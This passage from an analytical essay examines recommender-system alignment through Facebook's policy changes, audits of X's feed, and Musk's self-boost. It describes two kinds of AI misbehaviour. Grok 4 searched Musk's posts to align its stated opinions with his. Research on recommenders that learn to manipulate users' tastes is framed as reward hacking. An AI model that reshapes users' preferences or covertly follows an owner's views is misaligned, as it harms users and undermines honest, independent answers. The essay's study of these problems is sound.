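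The milder policy still had large effects. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, examined 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations. Reactions to the news organizations' posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to pages such as sports leagues and shops rose. Low-quality outlets lost the most. Facebook had found the reverse under its harsher plan, but it had counted views over a few months, while the study counted reactions over several years. Facebook could evidently keep political quarrelling down for years when its leaders wanted to.

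Meta then reversed the policy. In *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, Meta says it does not want to "get between people and the posts they may find valuable" and will treat politics more like other subjects. Users can still choose to see less political content. Meta may again recommend such content from accounts they do not follow, including through "Groups You Should Join", one of the two tools named in the 2016 presentation on extremist groups.

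The company has also withdrawn many of its published rules for demoting posts. Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* lists fourteen removals in July 2025, including the rules on suspicious virality, sensationalist health content and "inauthentic sharing". The last of these had absorbed an earlier rule about people who share very heavily into groups. Meta gave a reason for only one of the fourteen removals. Some of the demotions may continue under another name, as they did when Meta merged rules in 2022.

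Ravi Iyer, who worked on such problems at Meta for more than four years, argued in *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* (2025) that the ranking changes mattered more than the simultaneous end of fact-checking, which had drawn most of the attention. He asked whether Meta would restore the rewards for comments and shares on sensitive subjects, and whether it would do so worldwide. Meta's current policy refers only to "direct and indirect signals", which could include comments and shares.

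Political content has become more visible since the reversal. Talaga and colleagues found that average reactions to a news post rose from 633 to 1,193, with the gains confined to low- and medium-quality outlets. Their data stop in mid-February 2025, and their best estimate is that the rise began a month before Meta's announcement, so the election and the change of president may explain part of it. In *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, Giglietto (2026) studied Italian politicians, who should be less affected by an American inauguration. Re-elected members of parliament averaged about 53,000 views per post before the reduction and 15,000 at the lowest point, then recovered to 65% of the original level after the reversal. The paper also includes evidence that the old policy had worked badly: extremist accounts posted so much that their total weekly reach grew while it was in force.

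In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported a sharp rise in violent threats against US lawmakers on Facebook (eNCA, *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation*, 2026). The researchers blamed both looser moderation and greater exposure to political content (Ynetnews, *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*). Meta introduced both changes together, so the rise cannot be attributed to ranking alone.

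On the response test, Meta can't credibly claim that it didn't know the risks when it reversed the policy, because its staff had been documenting the risks of these tools since 2016. No figures are available for the cost test. If Meta measured how the old policy affected sessions, those results would help show whether it reversed the policy to recover lost use, to placate a new government or, as it maintains, to give people what they value.

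## Outside audits of Twitter and X

Much of the evidence about Facebook comes from leaked files. Researchers can still *audit* a recommender without such files or the company's help, which means recording what it shows people and comparing that with what they would otherwise have seen. Audits of Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X in 2023, have measured how far its feed departs from what users say they want, but it is harder to work out why it does.

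### Compared with what?

An audit needs a baseline, a second feed that represents what the user would have seen without the ranking. In a hypothetical example, 30 of the first 100 posts in Rosa's feed are angry. If 30% of all posts by the accounts she follows are angry, the ranking has not increased the share of angry posts, but if only 15% are, it has doubled that share.

Audits usually compare Twitter's ranking with a reverse-chronological baseline, which shows recent posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. Researchers say the ranking *amplifies* whatever it makes more visible than the baseline does. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, for example, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023) found that Twitter amplified tweets by far-left accounts by about 22% for far-left users who followed them. The study had only 51 such users, and the true figure could be anywhere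 from 5% to 43%.

This baseline accounts for users' choices about whom to follow, but it isn't neutral. An account that posts fifty times a day takes up more of a chronological feed than one that posts weekly. The ranking also affects whom people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) moved some users from the chronological feed to the ranked one for seven weeks. Because these users followed new accounts, their chronological feeds ended up with 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched. Authors adapt to rankings too, as BuzzFeed and the Polish party did on Facebook, so a chronological feed may be angrier than it would be if nobody had ever ranked posts. For both reasons, a comparison with the chronological feed can understate the ranking's total effect.

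The comparison also can't show whether users welcome the difference, so researchers have to ask them. Rosa may follow a columnist mainly for the angry posts and be glad to see them first.

TikTok's feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so the accounts a user follows provide no useful baseline. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) instead ran 323 experiments comparing dummy accounts trained on Democratic videos with dummy accounts trained on Republican ones. This method gives researchers tight control over each account's history, but dummy accounts have no wishes of their own, so it can't test whether the feed gives users what they want.

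### What Twitter's ranking added

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked real users about individual tweets. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts.

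Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked timeline while a screen hid the tweets from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. The participant then answered questions about all of these tweets, roughly twenty, in random order. The questions covered the emotions expressed in each tweet, the emotions it caused, and whether it was political. For political tweets, participants also rated how far left or right the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

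The table gives the difference between the two timelines in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a tweet's score and the average.

| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
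| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Anger in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger that readers felt, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 means that the average tweet in the ranked timeline is more partisan than about 59% of those in the chronological one, a modest shift from 50%. By the same calculation, the average political tweet in the ranked timeline is angrier than about 77% of those in the chronological one, which is a much larger increase. Readers may misjudge an author's tone, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets, and the results were broadly the same.

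For the last two rows, the survey asked users whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one they rated. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked timeline's choices, so the ranking wasn't simply working against them. But they liked its political tweets less than the political tweets they would have seen in chronological order. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so users could evidently spend longer on a feed even though they wanted different political tweets in it.

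Milli and colleagues predicted that the ranked timeline would leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test their rankings partly on whether people come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, which an executive who looked only at return visits might not have noticed.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a national survey. The study also measured feelings immediately after each tweet, so it can't show whether those feelings lasted.

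### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the same answers to build a third timeline. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see others like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want to, and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this timeline were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's, and fewer of them expressed hostility to either side.

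Nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this timeline and Twitter's.

A recommender that ranked perfectly by stated preference could therefore still fail on *W*, the public's interest, by keeping users hostile to one another. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility to the other side fell sharply, and readers did not see more from their own side. The small pool of tweets may also partly explain the original result. Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of the twenty, so there may have been few civil tweets by opponents to pick from.

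### Values and replies

A second audit surveyed people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security. A browser extension collected each person's Following feed, which contains posts by accounts they follow, and their For You feed, which X ranks. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, and the researchers calculated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach For You.

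They compared these results with users' own priorities using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated. Posts by the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. The values that X amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. X favored posts that expressed tradition, security or obedience to rules over posts about caring for others or protecting nature.

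| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

A replication found the same gap between the parties, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, at 0.04, so the misalignment is much better established for Democrats.

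Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply in order to argue. According to the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, X may treat their replies as interest and show them more such posts. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* goes further and states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table contradicts this for likes and reposts.

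The evidence about replies is thin. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, of which 6.8%, or about 65, were replies. The amplification figures describe the participants' posts as a whole, so although they show that X generally favours values most users do not put first, they cannot show whether it finds posts at odds with each user's own values, as the theory about replies would predict. The posts that drew the most engagement across X expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so another possible explanation is that the ranking simply favoured popular posts. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the cause of the party difference was still unclear. The paper itself calls for an experiment to test the mechanism.

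### What happens when researchers change the feed

An audit can establish that a feed is hostile, but testing whether the hostility affects people requires an experiment. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran one on X without the company's cooperation and reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed an extension that could reorder their For You feeds as they loaded.

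A language model checked each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. The feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

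Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings have taken about three years to cool by that much. The margins of error are wide, and the warming effect could be as small as 0.15 degrees. In surveys within the feed, people who saw less hostility also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the final survey.

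The experiment also bears on the cost test, because it found no significant effect on how much people used X. But with only a few hundred people per group, it can't rule out the 1% losses that matter to a large company, so it doesn't show that X could demote these posts without losing usage. Daily sessions were 2.6% lower in the group that saw less hostility than in its control group, and the share of posts that people liked was 16% lower. These differences may be chance, since sessions were also lower among people who saw more hostility. Facebook's own, much larger tests of demoting "bad for the world" posts did find a fall in sessions.

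In the 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram, researchers tested a chronological feed, removed reshared posts, and reduced posts from politically like-minded sources for some users. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, took the results as a sign that such changes to a feed can do little to reduce polarization.

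But a chronological feed changes many things at once. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Guess and colleagues, reports that it greatly reduced the time people spent on both platforms. On Facebook, people also saw fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones. Some of these effects may have cancelled each other out. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the posts they expected to do harm.

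Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed. Taking people off the ranked feed did not change their political views, which matches the result on Facebook, but putting people on it did. People moved onto the ranked feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republicans' policy priorities than those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They also began to follow conservative activists. People who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts, so much of its influence could persist.

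That would explain why switching a ranking off can have no effect even if it once changed people's views. This explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed may have been easier to influence in ways the researchers didn't measure. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties, so the study does not show that X's ranking as a whole made its users more polarized.

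### The emergency measures of 2020

The Facebook experiment with chronological feeds had a further problem. It compared the chronological feed with Facebook's ordinary ranking from 24 September to 23 December 2020, but Facebook changed that ranking partway through. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 "break-glass" measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, including the temporary "nicer news feed" that some employees wanted to keep.

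Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% between early November and the following March. They argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage, and that readers might wrongly attribute that advantage to Facebook's everyday ranking.

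To estimate the effect roughly, suppose the chronological feed had 100 untrustworthy posts and the ranked feed had 59. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's number by 24%, it would have had about 78 without them. That is still fewer than the chronological feed, but by 22% instead of 41%. The true correction could be quite different, because the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently and the experiment began more than a month before the election.

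Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports the replies. Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions but agreed the results applied only to the ranking in use at the time. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, an independent observer appointed by the project, said Facebook had announced them publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that the editor of Science, which had published the experiment, said no correction was warranted.

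That seems fair, since the experiment accurately compared two feeds that people used. But it can't show how the chronological feed would have compared with Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month, for misinformation or attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could change its ranking to look better while researchers are studying it, though in 2020 Facebook had an obvious reason to change its ranking apart from the study.

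### What an audit leaves open

Milli and colleagues' results fit both diagnoses. Twitter's managers may have mistaken engagement for what users value, or they may simply have wanted people to stay on the site.

Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay. If that was true of Twitter, it may have been losing users by ranking so heavily by engagement, and its objective was faulty even if the company cared only about its own size. Twitter could have tested this by ranking some users' feeds partly by stated preference for a year, much as Yara tested her boost. Records of who set the weight on replies and why, and any orders from X's owner, would also help distinguish a faulty objective from a misaligned principal.

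X has provided a little of this evidence. After Epstein and colleagues published their paper in August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies. In a post quoted by 404 Media, Bier wrote that the company had known that angry replies caused people to see more "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke). The previous month, it had multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends. Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, or roughly 90%. This was probably the change that Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* had described as a "small tweak". Bier justified that tweak at the time by saying that the replies section felt like a battleground with strangers.

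This points towards a faulty objective on the response test, because X knew of the problem and acted before the paper came out. But Bier did not say when the company first knew. X acted quickly if it found out in June 2026, but it left the problem in place for three years if it had known since 2023, when anyone could read the weight on replies in Twitter's published code. Bier also gave no figures for the effect on visits or time spent, so the change does not show how much of either X was prepared to lose.

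## X's owner and the ranking of posts

Elon Musk has had the final say over X's feed since October 2022, and he often posts publicly about what he wants from it. This makes X a simpler case in one respect than Facebook, where an outsider has to infer from memos and decisions what a group of executives wanted.

### The Super Bowl tweet

In February 2023, Musk and President Joe Biden tweeted their support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's tweet appeared on people's screens nearly 29 million times, while Musk's appeared about 9.1 million times before he deleted it.

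Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* uses interviews and internal documents to describe what followed. Musk flew back to the San Francisco area that night to demand answers. At 2:36 on Monday morning, his cousin James Musk asked every engineer online to help with "an issue with engagement across the platform". About 80 people worked on it, and Musk's deputies told the engineering team they would all lose their jobs if they didn't fix it.

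The engineers had two main theories. Many users had blocked or muted Musk in recent months, which would reduce his reach. There also seemed to be a technical fault, because by some internal estimates his tweets appeared only about half as often as their past performance warranted.

By Monday afternoon, Twitter was running new code that boosted Musk's tweets by a factor of 1,000. His tweets also bypassed the usual quality filters and the rule that stops one account from flooding the feed. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", and it applied only to Musk. Some people opened the app to find a dozen or more of his tweets and replies. By one internal estimate, over 90% of his followers now saw his tweets.

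Musk first responded with a joke, posting a picture of one woman, labelled "Elon's tweets", forcing milk on another, labelled "Twitter". He also promised "adjustments to the uh .… 'algorithm'". Platformer reported that the boost then remained in place at a factor below 1,000. Later that week, Musk denied on Twitter that his tweets had received an abnormal boost. He cited his likes and views over six months, relative to his follower count, as proof, and said a bug had briefly made replies as prominent as ordinary tweets.

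That denial leaves much unexplained. Musk's view counts could have stayed steady despite a boost if people were losing interest in him, as one of Twitter's two remaining principal engineers had recently told him. Musk fired that engineer. The bug could explain some of the replies, but not a multiplier that applied to a single account.

### What a boost gives up

Twitter's ranking normally put first the post its software predicted a user would respond to most. In an invented example, the best post available for Priya scores 0.80 and a post by Musk scores 0.02. Multiplying Musk's score by 1,000 raises it to 20 and puts his post first, even though the software predicted that Priya would respond far more to the other one. If Musk's post had already scored highest, it would have come first without the multiplier, so the multiplier changes Priya's feed only when the software predicts that she would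 respond more to another post.

Boosting one account is unusually good evidence about the operator's goal. Rewarding comments, as Facebook did, is consistent with several goals. But an operator that gives up engagement to promote one account must either want something other than engagement from that account's reach or believe that the software's estimates are wrong. If it wanted only revenue, it would drop the boost once a test showed that users were leaving. An owner who wants an audience may keep the boost anyway, accepting the lost engagement in exchange.

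Another of Musk's changes had a more ordinary motive. In March 2023 he announced that only verified accounts would be eligible for recommendation in For You, which he called the only realistic defence against swarms of AI bots (Fortune, 2023). Users could already buy verification through a subscription, so the rule also gave them a reason to pay. Favouring paying customers is a common way to make money, whereas a multiplier for the owner's posts brings in no revenue directly.

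The cost test is still incomplete here, because Platformer reports impressions but not visits or time spent. If a fault was hiding half of Musk's tweets, fixing it would probably have raised engagement, and he may have thought he was asking for a repair. But a repair would have put his account back under the normal rules, and the engineers instead exempted it from them. He may also have believed that his tweets drew people to the site, which would be a commercial motive. A test with and without the boost could have checked that belief.

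For the response test, the relevant fact is that Musk weakened the boost but did not remove it after an engineer had told him that interest in him was falling and he had seen the uproar. Platformer's account covers only about the first two days, which is a short time to judge a response. Even so, the episode is strong evidence that the system was serving Musk faithfully. Whether that makes him a *misaligned* principal depends on the harm, which in February 2023 was mostly annoyance. The harm would be much more serious if X used the same method to promote political posts before an election.

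### What the published code can show

Twitter published part of its ranking code at the end of March 2023. The code included labels for whether an author was Elon Musk, a "power user", a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter said the labels were only for metrics (Fortune, 2023), and soon removed them. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, nonetheless describes the earlier code as showing a preference for Musk's posts. The labels alone don't establish that, because measuring how many views an author's posts get doesn't increase the number.

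Tracking Musk's numbers could still have affected the ranking. If staff checked each new version of the feed for its effect on those numbers and discarded any version that lowered them, the feed would gradually come to favour him, even if no line of code promoted his posts. The evidence would be in the launch decisions, which Twitter did not publish.

The 2023 release was also incomplete. In an essay republished by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, Sol Messing called it highly redacted, though he saw no sign that the published parts were fake. The missing parts included the trained model, which is the file of numbers learned from past behaviour and used to make predictions.

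X's releases in 2026 gradually filled in more of the picture:

- **January.** X said it had left out the scoring weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher who simulates social networks, told Engadget that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.
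- **May.** X (2026) added a small demonstration model and said that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. Its description of the system mentions no special treatment for any named account. However, Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the code referred to more than sixty settings whose values were missing.
- **August.** X published the scoring weights, in a release 10 to 15 times larger than the previous code. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a report that users would also be able to download a list of any labels X had put on their account or posts.

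Since August, readers have been able to see what the score favours, though the weights keep changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, user Mick's commentary on the December release, lists five successive weights for a predicted click on "not interested", which fell from −43.2 in August to −55.72. At the latest weight, one such click cancels almost 79 likes. Mick also found that one switch affecting the ranking was missing from the public code, so he could not confirm whether a new penalty was active.

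Even if the public code contains no multiplier for Musk, one could still operate through a setting of that kind, which engineers can change without rewriting the code. The trained model could also favour him, even after a multiplier was removed. If his posts had spent months at the top of everyone's feed, the training data would contain many likes for them, and the model might predict more likes for him than he would otherwise get. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University made the general point to Engadget that a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever factors its designers include.

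In July 2026, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the public code, according to the Taiwanese report *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (TechNews, 2026). Such a check would be much better evidence than the code alone if it covered the settings and the trained model.

### The jump in July 2024

Researchers without access to the live system can look for sudden changes in how much attention an account gets. Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian media researchers, did this for the period around Musk's endorsement of Donald Trump on July 13, 2024. They compared engagement with Musk's posts to engagement with other prominent users' posts, then compared Republican-leaning accounts with Democratic-leaning ones. They looked for a *structural break*, a date on which typical engagement shifts so much that separate averages for before and after fit the data much better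 than one average for the whole period.

They found a break in mid-July. According to figures a reader quoted in the Slashdot discussion, Musk's views rose by 138% and his retweets by 238%. Tech Policy Press called the findings preliminary but said they suggested a possible bias in favour of Musk and some Republican-leaning accounts.

The timing makes it hard to tell whether a change to the ranking caused the shift in engagement. On July 13 a gunman tried to kill Trump. Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards, and the Republican convention opened on July 15. These events gave people reason to look up what Musk and leading Republicans were saying, even if the ranking hadn't changed. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, engagement shifted for all the accounts studied. That could reflect a change to the whole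 platform, as Graham and Andrejevic suggest, or a very busy month for political news. Comparing Musk with other accounts removes whatever affected everyone equally, but not the effect of his endorsement, which was news about him in particular.

Views of Musk's posts rose to 2.38 times their earlier level and retweets to 3.38 times, so retweets per view rose by about 42%. That ratio would probably have fallen if X had simply shown his posts to people who did not want to see them. The rise fits a surge of interest better, although a boost aimed at Trump's supporters could also have produced it. The study is therefore weak evidence of a second boost. Internal records of what X's engineers changed that week would show whether there was one.

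### A conservative feed that people use more

The best evidence that X's ranking affects politics is the 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. People who joined the ranked feed shifted toward more conservative opinions, including on the war in Ukraine, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Nature Asia reports that the ranked feed showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets.

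In a separate audit, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) found that X's default feed also leaned right for new accounts. A new account has not yet liked or followed anything, so its own behaviour can't be the reason. The researchers ran 120 dummy accounts for six weeks around the 2024 election and collected more than 9 million tweets. Some accounts behaved like left-leaning users, some like right-leaning ones, and the rest were balanced or neutral.

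Like the audits by Milli and Epstein and their colleagues, these studies fit both diagnoses. Musk could be responsible for this lean, since he shares many of the views that the feed promoted. But the ranked feed also raised engagement in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, so an owner interested only in advertising revenue could have chosen the same ranking as one who wanted to help conservatives. The experiment also took place a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and the ranking may simply have favoured popular posts.

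A ranked feed does not always increase engagement. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that moving everyone to a chronological feed would reduce retweets by 1.5 per user on average, but would increase engagement in about a third of months. If X kept a conservative lean through periods when that lean was reducing engagement, a commercial explanation would become less plausible. The clearest evidence against that explanation would be a conservative post that ranked higher than its predicted engagement and the published weights could explain. Researchers would need the live model's predictions to find one.

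### Grok and Musk's opinions

In July 2025, Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, a new version of the chatbot that also answers questions on X. Users asked it to say in one word which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and its visible reasoning showed that it had searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before replying. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour and found nothing in Grok's system prompt, its standing instructions, that told it to do this.

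xAI explained some days later that, when users asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. Knowing that xAI had built it, it then looked up what xAI or Musk had said so as to stay in line with the company. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Apparently nobody ordered Grok to search Musk's posts, whereas Musk had ordered the boost to his tweets. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the operator never conveyed this wish to the system, and the system acted on a guess. If such a guess is correct, the system still serves its operator faithfully. But Musk's posts could show only what he thought about the war, not whether he wanted a chatbot to repeat it. An owner with a strong view may still prefer a chatbot with a reputation for independence, because people will have little use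 for one that copies him.

If that was what Musk wanted, Grok had a faulty objective, and xAI's correction supports this reading. But the guess had some basis. A month earlier, Musk had publicly called one of Grok's answers about political violence false and said he was working on it, so he did want at least some answers to move closer to his own views. He may have objected only to how visible the searches were. In that case, a later version that gave his opinions without looking them up would serve him better, and the absence of a search would not show that its answers were independent of his views.

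The response test points towards a fault, since xAI acted within days. The cost test adds little, because the fix was only a short change to a prompt. xAI also made it after users had publicly ridiculed the searches, when keeping them would have hurt the company more than removing them.

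## Whether recommenders learn to change their users

The recommenders described so far raised their scores by choosing different posts. A recommender could also raise its score by changing its users so that they are easier to predict or please. If the operator wanted it only to serve the tastes people already had, this would be a clear case of reward hacking. It would also be hard to spot, because it could happen without any engineer writing code to change people.

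### Russell's argument

The best-known version of this idea appears in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell considers a feed whose software maximises the probability that users click on what it shows them. He argues that the software will change what users like, instead of just showing them what they already like, because more predictable users click more reliably and bring in more revenue. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he says, so the software makes people more extreme. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the results.

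For this to happen, extreme users must be more predictable, the feed must be able to make people more extreme, and training must find and reinforce that strategy. Russell cites no measurements of these conditions in the passage, and an endnote limits the claim to certain kinds of software. He writes there that a simple program trained on past examples to predict clicks may not have this effect unless a company puts it through A/B testing, which compares versions on different groups of users, but that reinforcement learning will if the system tracks the user's state or history. In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell still holds that such algorithms will learn to manipulate people, but writes only that this "may be contributing" to polarization.

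A sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would learn to change its users but doubts that current ones do. It argues that changing people is hard, so any gain from it may be small compared with random variation or with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing people's tastes from giving them information. For example, someone who discovers a YouTube channel and then watches all its videos may have wanted such a channel all along.

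### When a change of taste pays off

In an invented example, a feed shows Tomas one post a day for two days. He has a 50% chance of clicking on a calm post and a 30% chance of clicking on an angry one. But seeing an angry post makes him like them more, so the next day he has an 80% chance of clicking on another.

| Plan | Clicks expected on day 1 | Clicks expected on day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
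| Calm post both days | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Angry post both days | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A system trained to get the next click shows Tomas the calm post on both days, because 0.5 is more than 0.3, and his taste never changes. A system trained on total clicks over both days shows the angry post, losing 0.2 clicks on the first day and gaining 0.3 on the second.

In reinforcement learning, engineers set how much future rewards count by choosing a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The angry plan is worth 0.3 + 0.8γ and the calm plan 0.5 + 0.5γ, so the angry plan is worth more if γ is above two-thirds. The system can learn this without a concept of taste, by detecting that, across many users, an angry post on one day tends to precede extra clicks on the next.

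As the sceptic says, the real effect of one post is probably much smaller. Suppose it raises Tomas's chance of clicking on an angry post only to 52%. The angry plan then gets fewer clicks over two days, but if the change lasts, it has more in total after 11 days. Training can therefore reward even a small change, provided that the training covers enough days, and enough users to distinguish a two-point difference from chance.

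Operators have good reason to train recommenders on long-term results. A misleading headline may get a click today but drive the reader away next month, and training that counts only today's click ignores that loss. Unfortunately, long-term training would not only discourage misleading headlines but also reward the recommender for changing Tomas.

### Incentives that training can reveal

Setting γ to zero may not solve the problem. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a system judged on its accuracy can improve by predicting better or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. The incentive to change users can exist without affecting the system, as long as the benefit never influences training. They call such an incentive hidden, and they investigated what might reveal it.

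They used *population-based training*, in which many copies of a system learn side by side. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes the settings. Even if each copy learns only from its latest prediction, the procedure compares the copies later, when a copy that has changed its users may already be benefiting from the change.

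The simulated news feed had several types of user. Showing a user an article increased that type's interest in the topic, and each type visited more often when the top article interested it more. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the system accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that only fairly capable systems could exploit the incentive.

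Krueger and colleagues built the drift in users' interests into their simulation, so their result shows that a training method can accelerate such drift, but not that real readers drift. Still, a company that tests several versions of its feed and keeps the highest-scoring one is running a similar selection procedure, and Hao described Facebook launching new models this way. Such testing would probably select for changing users much more weakly than the simulated training did, because a company compares fewer versions and its tests are often short.

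Even without such selection, a system can be less short-sighted than its designers intended. In a simpler test, Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero for a single system, which should have made it ignore the future. In three of five runs, it kept giving up immediate reward for later reward. Its successive choices were usually the same, so it credited its current choice with benefits its previous one had produced.

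### Profiling, polarizing, satisfying

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines what it means for a recommender to exploit its influence over people. The definition compares two versions of the system, one trained in the ordinary world and one trained in a world where recommendations don't affect users' later tastes. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the first exploits *user tampering*.

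Kasirzadeh and Evans looked for this behaviour in a simulation, where a system recommended 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Of the five users, the strongly left-wing one, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

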